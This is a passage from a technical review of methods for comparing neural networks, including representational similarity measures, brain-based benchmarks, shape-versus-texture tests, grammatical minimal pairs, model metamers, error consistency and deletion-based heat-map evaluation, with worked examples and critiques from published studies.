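|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the original layer. CKA missed most of the damage to the representation because it weights each direction by its variance, so the few directions with the most variance largely determine the score.

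Projection-weighted CCA was the most sensitive to the damage but failed in the opposite way, rating the seventh layers of two BERT copies as less alike than one copy's seventh layer and any of its other layers. Ding and colleagues then checked how well each measure tracked differences in what the networks could do. Procrustes was the most consistent, but no measure did well on every task. For image networks' accuracy on corrupted photographs, the rank correlations were only 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA.

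A larger comparison, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), also found no measure that was best overall. It ran 24 measures through six tests on networks for images, text and graphs (data made of linked points). In one test, networks were trained on data with an artificial cue that matched the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance. A good measure should rate two networks as more alike if their cues were equally reliable. CKA scored a perfect 1.00 for ResNet-18 on photographs but 0.38 for BERT on film reviews. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was the little-used Jaccard similarity, which compares which inputs lie closest to each input in the two representations.

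CKA can also change when the network's behaviour barely changes. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that started with two identical representations and moved a single input's activations far enough to bring CKA almost to zero. Dot products grow with distance, so one extreme input can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) used stitching, which connects the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small trained layer. When the researchers stitched a network to itself, they could push CKA below 0.7 with essentially no loss of accuracy.

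*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, so a CKA of 0.7 does not mean that two networks share 70% of anything. Measured similarity also depends on the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that whether networks that look alike on one dataset also look alike on another depends mainly on their training objectives, and less on their architecture or size.

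### Nearest neighbours and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known use of similarity measures is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data, and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

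Their measure asks whether two networks agree about which inputs are close together. For each input *i*, let *N*ₐ(*i*) be the *k* inputs nearest to it in network A, and *N*ᵦ(*i*) the *k* nearest in network B. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is

*s* = average over *i* of |*N*ₐ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵦ(*i*)| / *k*.

If three of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other, that photograph contributes 0.3 to the similarity score. To compare an image network with a language network, researchers give photographs to the first and their captions to the second.

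Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those that did poorly. They then compared language networks with image networks, using photographs and captions from Wikipedia. Language networks that predicted text better also agreed more with image networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language networks that scored higher on tests of common sense and mathematics also agreed more with the image network DINOv2.

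### How width and depth inflate the scores

Larger networks usually have wider layers and more of them, and both can raise a similarity score even when the networks have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance level of CKA depends on the ratio of a layer's width *d* to the number of inputs *n*. For two layers of unrelated, normally distributed random numbers, CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for layers of 128 units and 0.80 for layers of 4,096. The chance level of the nearest-neighbour score is *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for *k* = 10 and the same number of inputs.

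The second problem arises because researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each provide 144 chances of a high score, and two with 48 layers each provide 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeating the whole analysis on mismatched inputs:

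1. Calculate the similarity for every pair of layers and take the maximum, *T*.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each photograph is paired with the wrong caption. Use the same shuffle for all its layers and take the maximum again.
3. Repeat the shuffle, for example 200 times, and find the value τ that only about 5% of the maximums exceed.
4. Report (*T* − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if *T* is below τ.

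In an invented example, a pair of small networks scores 0.44 with a τ of 0.30, and a pair of large networks scores 0.50 with a τ of 0.42. The large pair has the higher raw score, but its corrected score is lower, at 0.14 compared with 0.20 for the small pair.

Across 204 pairs of language and image networks, the correction removed much of the trend for measures that use all the distances in a layer. The correlation between linear CKA and the language network's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

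*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes part of this interpretation. The usual comparison is between a local measure of which inputs are related and a global measure of exact distances, so it changes both the scale and what is compared. When the paper separates the two, agreement about relations extends to the global structure, but agreement weakens as the test becomes stricter about distances. A nearest-neighbour score cannot settle the original claim by itself. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that such a score does not constrain distances, whereas the idealised theory behind the hypothesis implies that distances should match.

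### Agreement falls as the collection grows

The size of the collection also determines what the nearest-neighbour score measures. In a set of 1,024 varied photographs, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, and both networks will match the two. In a set of millions, the image network may match the car to another in the same pose, while the language network matches it to a caption about the same model of car. The networks then disagree even though both matches are reasonable.

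Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured this effect with DINOv2 and the language network OpenLLaMA. With *k* = 10, the score was 0.135 for 1,024 pairs and 0.008 for 15 million. With *k* = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The larger set has a lower chance level, but that accounts for less than a tenth of the drop at *k* = 10. Two image networks stayed about as similar when the collection grew, so a larger collection does not always lower the score. Agreement between images and text was also stable when *k* was kept at 1% of the collection.

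Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language networks agree on broad categories but organise the details within them differently. The local agreement that Gröger and colleagues reported may therefore be agreement about coarse categories, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection.

Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement stopped rising with ability among recent language networks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that it does keep rising if the captions are clean and informative, although image and language networks still agree much less with each other than networks of the same kind do. There is therefore solid evidence that networks share coarse structure but only weak evidence that they converge fully.

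The score is also a poor way to rank networks by ability. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text network with 109 million weights that agrees with image networks more closely than language networks 660 times its size do. Its training objective apparently affected this agreement more than its size did.

### Using the brain as a reference

Similarity scores can be used to rank networks by how similar each is to a reference. The reference can be another network, as DINOv2 was in some of these comparisons, or the errors people make on a task. Researchers have most often used recordings of brain activity, which give the response at many sites to each photograph, sound or sentence.

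Brain studies often use regression in place of a symmetric measure:

1. Present the same stimuli to the network and to people or animals, and record the responses.
2. Using some of the stimuli, fit a linear model that predicts each site's response from the activations of one layer.
3. Predict the responses to the remaining stimuli and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
4. Correct the correlation for noise in the recordings.

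The correction is necessary because a site's response to the same stimulus varies from one presentation to the next, so even a perfect model could not predict it exactly. A common formula for noise-corrected predictivity is

*r*′ = *r*(*y*, *ŷ*) / √(ρ_y ρ_ŷ).

Here *y* is the recorded response and *ŷ* is the prediction. The reliability ρ_y is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same responses, and ρ_ŷ is the correlation between predictions fitted to separate repeats. Some studies leave out ρ_ŷ, and studies that report explained variance square the result.

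Suppose the predictions are perfectly reliable and the raw correlation is 0.42 at two sites, whose reliabilities are 0.49 and 0.81. The corrected correlations are 0.60 and 0.47, so the network explains 36% of the explainable variance at the first site and 22% at the second. The correction makes sites comparable, but it doesn't change the ranking of networks at a single site, because ρ_y is the same for all of them.

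In 2018, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, which ranks image networks on both how well they predict recordings from macaque visual cortex and how closely their object recognition matches that of people. In 2023, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues compared audio networks using brain scans of people listening to everyday sounds. Most networks predicted the auditory cortex better than a standard model based on fixed sound filters, but some that excelled at their own tasks did substantially worse. Networks trained to recognise speech in background noise predicted the same scans better than those trained on speech in quiet, a useful comparison because the training changes while the brain data stay fixed.

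For text, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best language networks predicted nearly all the explainable variance in some recordings of people reading sentences. Networks that were better at predicting the next word also tended to have higher brain scores. But Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues re-examined those recordings in 2024 and found a serious flaw in how studies had divided them into fitting and test data. Random division put neighbouring moments, which have similar brain responses, in both sets. With this division, a trivial feature that captured only closeness in time predicted the responses better than the language networks did. Sentence length and position could explain why untrained networks had also scored surprisingly well.

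Even when the data are split properly, very different networks can get the same regression score. Suppose the brain's response to four stimuli is (1, 1, −1, −1). Networks C and D both have this feature, but C also has (3, −3, 3, −3) and D has (3, −3, −3, 3). A regression can give the second feature zero weight, so both networks predict the response perfectly. Yet most of what they represent is different, and their CKA is only 0.01.

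Conwell and colleagues compared many image networks and found that convolutional networks and transformers predicted activity in human visual cortex about equally well when other factors were held constant. Equal performance on this measure is therefore weak evidence that two networks work alike. The choice of training images made more difference than architecture, and Huh and colleagues cite this work as evidence that training data plays a large role.

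The network with the highest brain score may not be the most brain-like. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that regressions with very many inputs can inflate brain scores and fail to identify the networks most like the brain. They also cite a study in which the choice of similarity measure changed which networks seemed most brain-like. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), CKA gave higher agreement than another measure in one high-level visual area and lower agreement in early visual areas, although the two measures had a correlation of 0.91 across the brain. A ranking based on a single area could therefore depend on the measure even when the measures mostly agree.

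## Test inputs designed to tell networks apart

Researchers can use similarity scores and brain recordings to compare what happens inside networks. They can also compare the networks' answers, because "cat" means the same thing whether the layer behind it has 64 units or 2,048. Ordinary test photographs are poorly suited to this because different rules often give the same answer on them. In Lipton's basketball example, a grey basketball and an orange traffic cone would distinguish a network that relies on colour from one that relies on shape.

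### Shape against texture

An image network could recognise a cat by its outline or by its fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which these cues point to different classes:

1. Collect 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, from 16 categories. Keep only pictures that all four networks in the study classify correctly.
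2. Use style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the texture of another, to give objects the texture of a different category. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such pictures.
3. Show the pictures to networks and people, and record which of the 16 categories they choose.
4. Count the answers that match the shape (*n*ₛ) and those that match the texture (*n*ₜ), and ignore the rest.

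The score is

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ).

If a network assigns 200 pictures to the shape's category, 600 to the texture's and 480 to some other category, its shape bias is 25%.

Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The researchers then trained another ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph has the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicts the class. Its shape bias was 81%, so the architecture alone does not make a network favour texture. This network was less accurate than the standard ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs (60.2% against 76.1%), so accuracy and shape bias rank the two networks in opposite orders.

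Later networks came closer to people's preference for shape. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) found that vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most convolutional networks, though none of the networks matched people. Shape bias also rose steadily with the strength of adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. However, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still mostly followed texture on a small set of pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, while networks trained with guidance from language shifted towards shape.

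### What shape bias measures

Recent critics dispute what can be inferred from these answers about the cues a network uses. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks combine evidence from the whole picture, which gives the texture's class an advantage. The human participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have steered them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the first objection by removing the texture from the background. This raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did.

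The formula also doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Shape bias can therefore rise simply because a network gets worse at recognising textures. When the researchers stored ResNet weights with fewer and fewer bits, shape bias rose although accuracy fell.

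Restricting the answers to a few categories also changes the measured shape bias. Kim and colleagues found that a group of convolutional networks averaged 4% accuracy for shape and 21% for texture when the networks could choose any ImageNet class, but 20% and 30% when the choice was restricted. These averages correspond to shape biases of 16% and 40% for the same networks and pictures. Published scores can also differ in how they combine categories. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, reports the median of the categories' scores.

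Burgert and colleagues propose removing one cue at a time and dividing the remaining accuracy by the accuracy on the original photographs. They smoothed away fine texture, shuffled a 3 by 3 grid of patches to disrupt the overall shape, or shuffled a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shapes as well. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing and 83% after the 3 by 3 shuffle. It kept only 28% after the 6 by 6 shuffle, compared with 76% for people and 62% for a ResNet-50 with a more modern training procedure. They conclude that older convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape.

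However, the alterations were not equally strong. In the researchers' checks, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finest shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The results are therefore more reliable for comparing two networks under the same alteration than for deciding which cue matters most to a single network.

Kim and colleagues instead built REFINED-BIAS, a set of 6,000 pictures that presents shapes and textures separately. For each cue, they average 1/*r* across the pictures, where *r* is the correct label's rank among all the labels the network can give. For example, three pictures with ranks of 1, 2 and 4 give a score of (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. Because shape and texture have separate scores, a network that recognises both well no longer looks the same as one that recognises neither.

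The new test, REFINED-BIAS, changes some conclusions. On the original pictures, adversarial training seemed to increase the preference for shape more than methods designed to do so, but its effect was not significant on REFINED-BIAS. Only one of three OpenCLIP networks (an open version of CLIP) showed a significant shape preference on the original pictures, while all three did on the new ones. Kim and colleagues validated their test partly by checking that methods expected to promote shape did so, so its agreement with those expectations is weak evidence. The test also measures how well a network can use each cue alone, not which cue it follows when they conflict.

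### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

Language networks assign a probability to each next token, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence. *BLiMP* (2019), the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, uses this to test grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. A program generated the sentences from templates that linguists had written, and people checked the labels. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives this example:

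- Craig explored that grocery store.
- Craig explored that grocery stores.

A network passes a pair if it gives the first sentence the higher probability. Its score is the percentage of pairs it passes, and guessing gives 50%. The test requires no trained probe, and two networks can take the same test even if they split words differently. But many commercial services do not give the probability of a user-supplied sentence, so scores for the newest commercial networks are scarce.

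Networks with the same average score can make different kinds of errors. A network that passes every pair in 57 sets and none in the other ten scores 85%, the same as one that passes 85% of the pairs in every set. The first has probably learned ten wrong rules, while the second makes scattered errors.

A network can also pass because of word frequency, without any knowledge of grammar. It might prefer the first sentence about Craig only because "grocery store" is more common than "grocery stores". Adding the reverse pair, "those grocery stores" and "those grocery store", would control for this. A network that always prefers "store" would pass only one of the two pairs, scoring 50%, while a network that has learned agreement would pass both.

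Each extra token usually lowers a sentence's probability, so *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens. This can reverse the result. In the invented example below, the ungrammatical sentence contains a word that the network splits into two tokens.

| | Tokens | Log probability | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical sentence | 5 | −20 | −4.0 |
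| Ungrammatical sentence | 6 | −21 | −3.5 |

The network passes when scored by the total but fails when scored by the average. Another network might not split that word, so the choice of formula could affect the two networks differently. A careful comparison would use the same formula for both and check the result on pairs of equal length.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also criticises BLiMP's templates for producing sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. The sentences average fewer than ten tokens, so a high score doesn't show that a network can keep track of grammar across a long paragraph. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) uses similar collections for Chinese and German, but these cover different areas of grammar, so a score of 90% in one language does not mean the same as 90%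 in another.

### Sounds and images that a network treats as the same

Cue-conflict pictures and sentence pairs test rules that researchers have already thought of. Model metamers can reveal differences that nobody has named. They are synthetic inputs that differ from a natural one but produce nearly the same activations in a chosen layer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used them to compare networks with people. For a spoken word, the method works like this:

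1. Run the recording through the network and save one layer's activations.
2. Start from noise and adjust the sound step by step until it produces almost the same activations.
3. Play the result to people and ask which word they hear.

All the later layers depend on the matched one, so the network classifies both sounds as the same word. If people cannot recognise the synthetic version, the network must be discarding differences that people rely on.

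Feather and colleagues tested more than a dozen image networks with 16 classes of object, and two audio networks with 793 words. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time for the images and 0.1% for the words. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), people could still recognise some of the images made from early layers. For deep layers, their accuracy fell almost to chance on images and also fell sharply on sounds. Adversarial training helped the most, but no training method made the metamers fully recognisable.

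How recognisable these inputs are also depends on the search method. A layer may respond almost identically to a vast number of inputs, and the procedure finds only one of them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different search that produced images further from the original than metamers are. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks classified these images far more accurately than they classified metamers. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that metamers from the late layers of single networks were unrecognisable, but that matching several networks at once could produce natural-looking ones. Unrecognisable metamers are good evidence that a network ignores something people need for recognition, but they do not show that every image the network classifies as a cat is unrecognisable to people.

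Comparing two networks also requires matching their layers, because metamers from deeper layers are harder to recognise. The test also doesn't show whether a network reacts to tiny changes that people ignore, since a network that does could still have perfectly recognisable metamers.

### Measuring whether networks make the same mistakes

If two networks follow the same rule, they should fail on the same inputs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with error consistency. They record only whether each answer is right or wrong, and correct for the agreement expected by chance. For two networks with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, that is

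*c* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

If the observed agreement is *o*, error consistency is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*o* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

Two networks that are each 90% correct agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. If they actually agree on 91%, κ = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For 1,000 pictures, the counts are:

| | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 855 |
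| Both wrong | 10 | 55 |
| Only one right | 180 | 90 |

Raw agreement rises by only nine percentage points, but the networks share 55 mistakes instead of ten. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa for two equally accurate networks as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent. That share is half in this example.

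Kappa is harder to interpret when the two networks' accuracies differ. A network that is 90% correct and one that is 60% correct can agree on at most 70% of items, and they would agree on 58% by chance. Their kappa therefore cannot exceed (0.70 − 0.58)/0.42, or about 0.29, even if the weaker network is wrong on every item that the better one gets wrong.

The 2020 study compared 16 convolutional networks with people on silhouettes, line drawings and cue-conflict pictures. The networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other, but their agreement with people was close to chance on two of the three sets. High consistency would not prove that two systems work the same way, just as two sorting algorithms can produce the same list by different steps.

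Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 study turned such comparisons into a benchmark, model-vs-human. It covers 52 networks and 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, blurred photographs and the cue-conflict pictures. In a laboratory, 90 people completed 85,120 trials. Each network gets three scores:

- **Accuracy difference:** the average squared gap between its accuracy and that of people.
- **Observed consistency:** the proportion of pictures that it and a person both get right or both get wrong.
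- **Error consistency:** the average kappa between it and each person.

The benchmark ranks the networks on each score and averages the three ranks, so kappa determines only part of the final order. The accuracy difference penalises a network equally for being more or less accurate than people. The best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the 17 sets, but a large gap in error consistency remained. CLIP came close to people on all the main measures.

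The same study compared networks with each other. The table shows their error consistency with a standard ResNet-50.

| Compared with | Sketches | Stylised | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

On every set, the standard ResNet-50 made mistakes more like those of VGG-16 than those of the ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures, which suggests that training data matters more than architecture here. But part of the difference is probably due to accuracy. A network trained on stylised pictures recognises them much better than a standard one, and this gap limits how high the kappa between the two can be.

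The human benchmark is also too imprecise to rank networks in detail. Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the trials, and found that every network's interval overlapped with its neighbour's. Kendall's tau between the original ranking and the resampled ones averaged 0.88, so about 94% of pairs kept the same order if there were no ties. The broad order was fairly stable, but small differences in rank were unreliable. In Brain-Score's version of the test, CLIP was first, but any of the next several networks could have been second. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per network or person, with accuracy of about 75%, because kappa becomes unstable when there are few mistakes or few correct answers.

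### Making inputs on which two networks disagree

Most pictures are little help in judging which of two good networks is more like people. In the calculation above, both networks are right or both are wrong on 91% of pictures, so a person's answers on those pictures cannot favour either network by this measure. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes making pictures on which the networks give different answers.

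To compare two networks that classify handwritten digits, a researcher could choose a target of 3 for network A and 7 for network B. An algorithm then adjusts an image's pixels to raise whichever is lower, A's probability for 3 or B's for 7. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, it raises B's. When both are high, the researcher shows the picture to people. The result counts against B if they see a 3, against A if they see a 7, and against both if they see neither. Human judgments cannot agree with both networks, so every such picture is evidence against at least one.

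This differs from the usual search for adversarial examples, which tries to make one network give a wrong answer. An image that fools network A may fool network B in the same way, in which case it does not tell them apart. The usual search also starts from a known correct label, while a controversial image needs no label until people judge it.

Repeating this for every pair of networks ranks them by how well they agree with people. Nine networks make 36 pairs, and a tenth adds nine more. Each new network also needs new pictures, because the old ones were not designed to expose its errors and would not give a fair comparison. Researchers also have to check that the search finds equally strong disagreements for every pair.

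### Generating scenes with known properties

Researchers can control what a test contains by generating its data. *ShapeWorld* (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2017) introduced a program that draws simple coloured shapes and writes statements about them. A network has to decide whether a statement is true of a picture, for instance that a red square is to the left of a blue circle. A researcher can change the shapes' positions and nothing else, and can balance true and false statements so that a network that always answers "true" scores 50%.

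The program can also withhold combinations of properties from training. A network might be trained on red squares and blue circles, then tested on a red circle. It should handle the new combination if it has learned colour and shape as separate properties, but fail if it has memorised whole objects.

Kuhnle (2020), in *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds*, likens testing networks with specially designed inputs to unit testing in software, where programmers check each small function separately. He tested several networks that answer questions about pictures, and scored statements about numbers and spatial relations separately. Earlier work had judged the networks comparable overall, but he found substantial differences on some kinds of statement.

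Controlled scenes can also separate rules that tend to give the same answers on ordinary pictures. To decide whether most squares are red, a network could count the squares or compare the areas of colour. The two rules give different answers for a scene with four small red squares and three large blue ones. But if researchers train each network on generated scenes before the test, the result shows which design learns the task better from those scenes, not what a network trained on photographs has already learned.

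### Do the results carry over to natural inputs?

A network may respond to artificial inputs in ways it never would to natural ones. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) found that convolutional networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but recognised that the pictures' unfamiliar style could explain this. They made the cue-conflict pictures partly to look more like natural photographs. Even so, Kim and colleagues report low accuracies with all the labels available, which suggests that many of these pictures were still too strange for the networks.

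The cue that a network follows when cues conflict can differ from the cue it depends on for accuracy. When a photograph shows both a cat's outline and its fur, a network may use both. In an artificial picture where the outline and fur indicate different animals, the stronger cue may determine the answer, even though the network could have classified the photograph without it. Burgert and colleagues therefore treat preference in a conflict and loss of accuracy after removing a cue as different properties.

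The main argument for artificial inputs is that natural ones rarely distinguish between the rules a network might have learned. Geirhos and colleagues support this argument in their 2020 study with an example from neuroscience, where showing animals simple bars revealed how cells in the visual system respond. A photograph of an ordinary cat can't show whether a network relies on outline or fur if both always lead to the right answer.

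Researchers can test whether a result on artificial inputs predicts anything about natural ones. In the 2018 study, a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylised photographs, then again on ordinary ones alone, located objects in photographs better than the standard network, scoring 75.1 against 70.7 on a standard measure. The improvement is consistent with a benefit from using shape, but stylised training changes more than shape bias. Burgert and colleagues cite work suggesting that it can make networks more robust to distortions independently of shape bias.

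A more direct check would use photographs in which shape and texture conflict naturally, such as a dog in a zebra costume or a chair covered in fake fur. If network A also follows shape more often than network B on these, the ranking from stylised pictures holds for real photographs too. If the order changes, the original result may still be correct for stylised pictures, but it does not justify saying that A relies more on shape in general.

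## Comparing heat maps and circuits across networks

Artificial pictures and sentences show which cue a network follows, but not which parts of an ordinary input it relied on. Deletion tests examine this by removing the parts of an ordinary input that a heat map marks as important. If the map is right, the network's output should fall quickly. Researchers mostly use these tests to compare heat map methods on one network, but in *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found 11 studies at leading machine learning venues that used the resulting scores to compare networks.

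### Deleting the most important parts first

For a network that classifies film reviews, the test works like this:

1. Rank the words of a review by their scores in the heat map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked word with a neutral token and record how far the network's output has fallen.
3. Replace the next word as well, record the total fall, and continue until no words are left.
4. Average the falls.

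The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₍ᵢ₎)].

Here *N* is the number of words, *f*(*x*) is the output for the whole review, and *x*₍ᵢ₎ is the review without its *i* highest-ranked words. Researchers call this score comprehensiveness, and higher is better. They also compute a score called sufficiency by deleting the lowest-ranked words first. Lower is better for this score, because deleting unimportant words should change the output little.

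The highest and lowest scores a ranking of the words can achieve depend on the network. Edin and colleagues show this with four toy networks that each take four inputs. Every network outputs 1 when all the inputs are 1, and deleting an input sets it to 0. The last column gives the average score over all 24 possible orders, calculated from the definition rather than taken from the paper.

| Toy network | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | Average order |
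|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃ + 0.4*x*₄ | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| 0.1*x*₂ + 0.7*x*₃ + 0.2*x*₄ | 0.350 | 0.900 | 0.625 |
| 0.7(*x*₁ or *x*₂) + 0.3(*x*₃ or *x*₄) | 0.325 | 0.600 | 0.417 |
| 0.7(*x*₁ and *x*₂) + 0.3(*x*₃ and *x*₄) | 0.650 | 0.925 | 0.833 |

A perfect heat map scores 0.75 on the first network and 0.90 on the second. The second score is higher only because that network relies mainly on one input. In the third network, deleting *x*₁ has no effect while *x*₂ is present, but in the fourth it immediately lowers the output by 0.7. The worst deletion order for the fourth network therefore scores higher than the best one for the third.

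Edin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score to the range available for that network and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest)/(highest − lowest).

In an invented example, network A scores 0.40 in a range of 0.35 to 0.45, and network B scores 0.30 in a range of 0.10 to 0.32. A has the higher raw score, but B has the higher normalised score, at 0.20/0.22 = 0.91 compared with 0.05/0.10 = 0.50 for A.

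### What normalisation changes

Finding the exact limits means trying every order, and even 12 words can be ordered in about 479 million ways. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orders one word at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. They run it once for the highest score and once for the lowest, doubling the number kept until the limits stop changing. Keeping five was enough for most of their datasets, but one collection of news articles needed 1,000. Keeping five, the search took about ten minutes on a text of 512 tokens.

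The tests covered eight heat map methods and 12 language networks. The networks had four architectures (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2), and each was trained on one of five datasets. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on film reviews and 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp. A raw score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the first network but poor for the second.

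The table shows Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after normalisation, where 1 means that no pair changed order.

| Texts | Networks: comprehensiveness | Networks: sufficiency | Methods: comprehensiveness | Methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
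| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The rankings of methods on a single network barely changed, so the results of older studies that compared only methods mostly still hold. The rankings of networks often changed, especially for sufficiency. The SNLI and AG-News figures are rough because only three networks were trained on each dataset, which gives only three pairs to compare.

Even normalised scores still have a different baseline on each network. For the toy networks in the table, a random order has an average normalised score of 0.33 on the "or" network and 0.67 on the "and" network. A comparison should therefore also report the scores of random heat maps on each network.

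Even with that correction, a higher score does not show that a network is easier to understand. On Yelp reviews, the best method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT and 0.44 for a RoBERTa, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that heat map methods rest on assumptions, such as words contributing independently, that fit some networks better than others. If so, the score measures how well a method suits a network. Normalisation also removes differences in how many words each network relies on, which may matter. The researchers recommend measuring these differences separately, using entropy.

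Heat-map methods with the same name can also compute maps differently for different networks. Alber notes that several methods split a network into parts before working backwards through it, that different splits can give different maps, and that some methods cannot handle certain architectures at all.

### Unnatural inputs and retraining

A photograph with half its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training data. The output might fall because the network has lost information it needs, or because it handles unfamiliar inputs badly. This problem can also distort comparisons between networks. GPT-2 has no neutral mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced deleted words with the end-of-text marker. On one dataset, deleting the important words first then had about the same effect as deleting the unimportant ones first, perhaps because a few of these markers were enough to disrupt the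 network's output.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much a network's accuracy can fall because altered images are unfamiliar to it. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New copies of the network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs, not from lost information.

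ROAR (remove and retrain) tests a heat-map method by deleting the pixels it ranks highest in every training and test photograph, training new networks from scratch and measuring their accuracy. If the method is good, accuracy should drop more than it does after random deletion. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random deletion, while two methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of a photograph did far better. The test takes a lot of computation, since comparing 18 methods on three datasets required 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each.

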